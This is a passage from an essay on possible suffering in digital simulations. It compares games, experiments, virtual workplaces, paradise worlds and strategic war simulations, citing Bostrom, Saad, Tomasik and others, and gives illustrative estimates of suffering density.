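Many games already consist of fighting. Sotala and Gloor imagine huge simulations of fantasy warfare full of sentient characters who exist only for players to hurt. They note that players today commonly kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, so sentient victims could greatly outnumber everyone else in the civilization. A game might also create a soldier when the battle starts and delete him when the player wins, so he would spend his whole life in combat.

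The total could still be fairly small. If a billion players each killed 1,000 sentient characters, and each character existed for ten minutes, the victims would live for about 19 million person-years. A bargainer might run 369 simulated wars to estimate the odds. If each war lasted two years and involved 10 million people, the wars would contain about 7.4 billion person-years. The players would have to kill that many characters every day for a year to come close.

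Simulations run for entertainment can also be pleasant for the people inside them. Tomasik quotes the economist Robin Hanson's example of a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated so that one guest from the future can attend. At first, only the partygoers and perhaps a few people visible from the building need to exist. If the guest goes for a walk, the simulation might replace the partygoers with people in the street. Tomasik adds that rich and powerful people may be more entertaining to simulate than farmers, and that they rarely suffer anything as bad as torture, except perhaps near the end of life.

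When a game does include victims, its designers may be able to fake them. Bostrom describes "shadow-people", simulated only well enough that the fully simulated people don't notice anything suspicious. He isn't sure that they would take much less computation, or that anything could behave exactly like a human without being conscious. But a game character may only have to convince a player for a few minutes, whereas a strategist may have to predict how a besieged city will behave for a year.

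It is unclear whether designers would bother with fakes. Sotala and Gloor cite West's view that people are generally "not evil, just lazy", which suggests that they would accept harmless substitutes that were cheap enough. West concedes that the same desire for efficiency could lead designers to fill games with sentient characters. Saad warns that designers might also create sentient characters without knowing it. Some audiences might want real victims, as Roman audiences did at gladiator fights.

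### Experiments

Simulation could make many scientific and medical experiments kinder. Saad suggests that researchers might test a drug on simulated animals that are unconscious or have only positive experiences. They could also use unconscious simulated people in challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately expose subjects to a disease. He cites a case in which computer simulations based on human biology predicted a drug's damage to the heart better than animal experiments did. Such predictions can be useful without anyone experiencing the simulated damage.

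Some experiments do need subjects that can feel. One benefit Saad imagines is discovering a psychological treatment that would reduce future suffering by 1%, and testing it might well require subjects who suffer. He also proposes testing digital systems for consciousness, which means using subjects that might be conscious. Tomasik imagines scientists exploring the range of possible minds by simulating enormous numbers of simple learning agents that can feel pain and pleasure.

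Of the other purposes for simulation, disaster research is the closest to strategy. Saad sees promise in simulating catastrophes to learn how to prevent them, but he also lists such simulations among possible moral catastrophes. A health agency that repeatedly simulated plagues could have as high a share of crisis runs as an army that simulated wars. The agency's motives would be better, but its simulated patients might suffer at least as much as the army's simulated civilians.

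Ethical safeguards are harder to apply to strategic simulations than to most medical ones. Saad says simulated testing could let participants consent, but a strategist can't ask a simulated minister to consent to an ultimatum without revealing that the ultimatum is a test. The strategist also can't give the minister only positive experiences, because a minister who felt no fear might answer differently from the real one.

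### Virtual workplaces

In a virtual workplace the employer chooses the conditions, and competition may force it to choose harsh ones. Sotala and Gloor quote a passage in which Bostrom imagines a worker as a runner on a steep treadmill, aching and gasping for air, whose next break, in 49 years, will be death. Bostrom raises this as a possibility rather than a prediction, because unhappy minds might turn out to be more productive. Hanson is more optimistic and expects emulated human brains to be generally happy, though they would spend most of their time working. Sotala and Gloor reply that his argument depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being.

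They also discuss the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, as fear prompts escape, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and other resources. A superintelligence that wanted workers with fixed responses and no resources of their own might therefore give them negative emotions and few positive ones. Saad adds that someone could threaten to move unproductive digital minds into worse simulations.

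Suffering is probably still less concentrated in simulations run for work than in simulations of war. An employer loses output if its workers are in too much agony to concentrate, whereas a strategist may lose nothing when simulated civilians are in agony. But a strategist can stop a war simulation once it has an answer, while an employer has a reason to keep a profitable workplace running indefinitely, so even mild distress there could add up to a very large total.

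### Worlds built for enjoyment, and for cruelty

Saad thinks that much of the future's expected positive value lies in virtual paradises. Digital minds would probably be cheaper to produce than humans and much faster at processing information, so if they can have experiences, they could have far more of them. He suggests that our solar system alone might support trillions of minds with superhuman welfare. Strategic simulations are plausibly much denser in suffering than these worlds, because a paradise's designers would try to remove all suffering except hardships that the inhabitants wanted, such as a difficult climb.

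The main danger is that one person's paradise might have to include other people. If a visitor wants to be a war hero, the simulation must also contain enemies and perhaps victims, whose lives would resemble those in the violent games above. Bostrom suggests that advanced beings may regard recreation as a very inefficient way to get pleasure, since they could stimulate the brain's reward centres directly using far fewer resources. If so, they would have no reason to simulate a war for pleasure.

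Other simulations might contain suffering because their makers want it there, to make a threat credible or to satisfy a wish to hurt someone. Saad sees no reason to think that the worst human suffering is close to the worst possible, so digital minds might suffer in ways that no human can. Sotala and Gloor report an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that even a weak bias towards benevolence could lead civilizations to create more optimized pleasure than optimized suffering. The greater amount of pleasure would not reduce the victims' suffering.

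Emotions in strategic simulations probably wouldn't be far more intense than those on Earth. Tomasik expects emotions in simulations run for scientific or historical purposes to be closer to Earth's in intensity than those in worlds built for intense experience, which might be far stronger. A strategist also needs accuracy, and a simulated soldier who felt a million times as much pain as a real one would be useless for predicting what the real one would do. Accuracy is a reason to include suffering, but only at a realistic intensity.

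### Simulations with more than one purpose

Many simulations would serve several purposes. Saad suggests that superintelligent systems might simulate history to predict human behaviour better. If historians have already run the simulation, a strategist who only reads the results adds no suffering. Tomasik speculates that simulators who had unlimited computing power and cared only about science might run every possible history once and then look up whatever they needed.

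A strategist who restarts a historical simulation from a saved state adds suffering. Suppose historians have simulated a country of 10 million people for a century, at a density of 0.22. The strategist takes the state saved on the eve of a war and runs 1,000 branches from it, each lasting two years at a density of 0.30. The branches add 20 billion person-years to the original one billion, so they account for nearly all the suffering and raise the density of the whole set to about 0.30.

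Simulations of evolution also complicate the comparison. An AI might simulate life on other planets to find out which rivals it may meet, as the paperclip maximizer in *Our Reality* does. That purpose is strategic, but most of the simulated creatures could be animals. If these runs count as strategic, they might account for more of the suffering in strategic simulations than all the simulated wars do, and little of that suffering would come from over-representing crises.

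Even simulations run to find an ideal future could produce bad worlds. Saad proposes that a civilization should simulate its options for the long-term future before choosing one, so that it doesn't overlook a serious flaw. If the simulated people were sentient, some of them might have to live in the flawed versions.

### Less dense simulations with more suffering in total

Simulations run for another purpose can have a lower density of suffering than strategic ones and still contain more suffering in total if they include much more experience. To estimate the computing power needed to simulate all of human history, Bostrom assumes 100 billion people living 50 years each, or 5 trillion person-years. At a density of 0.22, one such simulation would contain as much suffering as about 183,000 simulated two-year wars, each in a country of 10 million people, at a density of 0.30.

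Tomasik guesses that about one ten-thousandth of an advanced civilization's sentient experience will go into ancestor simulations of some kind. He thinks this is probably too high, but he raised it to allow for a small chance that civilizations devote far more to them. He doesn't give a figure for strategic simulations. Counting runs wouldn't be enough to work out their share, because, as he points out, the same computer can run a few long, detailed simulations or many short or crude ones.

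Suppose strategic wars make up 0.1% of all simulated experience, virtual workplaces 10%, and worlds built for enjoyment the remaining 89.9%. Suppose also that extreme suffering takes up 3% of people's time in the wars, 0.1% in the workplaces and none in the worlds built for enjoyment. The last column below counts extreme suffering 100 times as heavily.

| Purpose | Density | Suffering per 10,000 hours of all experience | With extra weight on extreme suffering |
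|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic wars | 0.30 | 3 | 33 |
| Virtual workplaces | 0.12 | 120 | 219 |
| Worlds built for enjoyment | 0.001 | 9 | 9 |

Without the extra weight, the worlds built for enjoyment contain three times as much suffering as the wars, although an hour in a war is 300 times as bad on average. With the extra weight, the wars contain more than three times as much as those worlds. The workplaces contain the most either way, but the extra weight reduces their total from 40 times that of the wars to about seven times.
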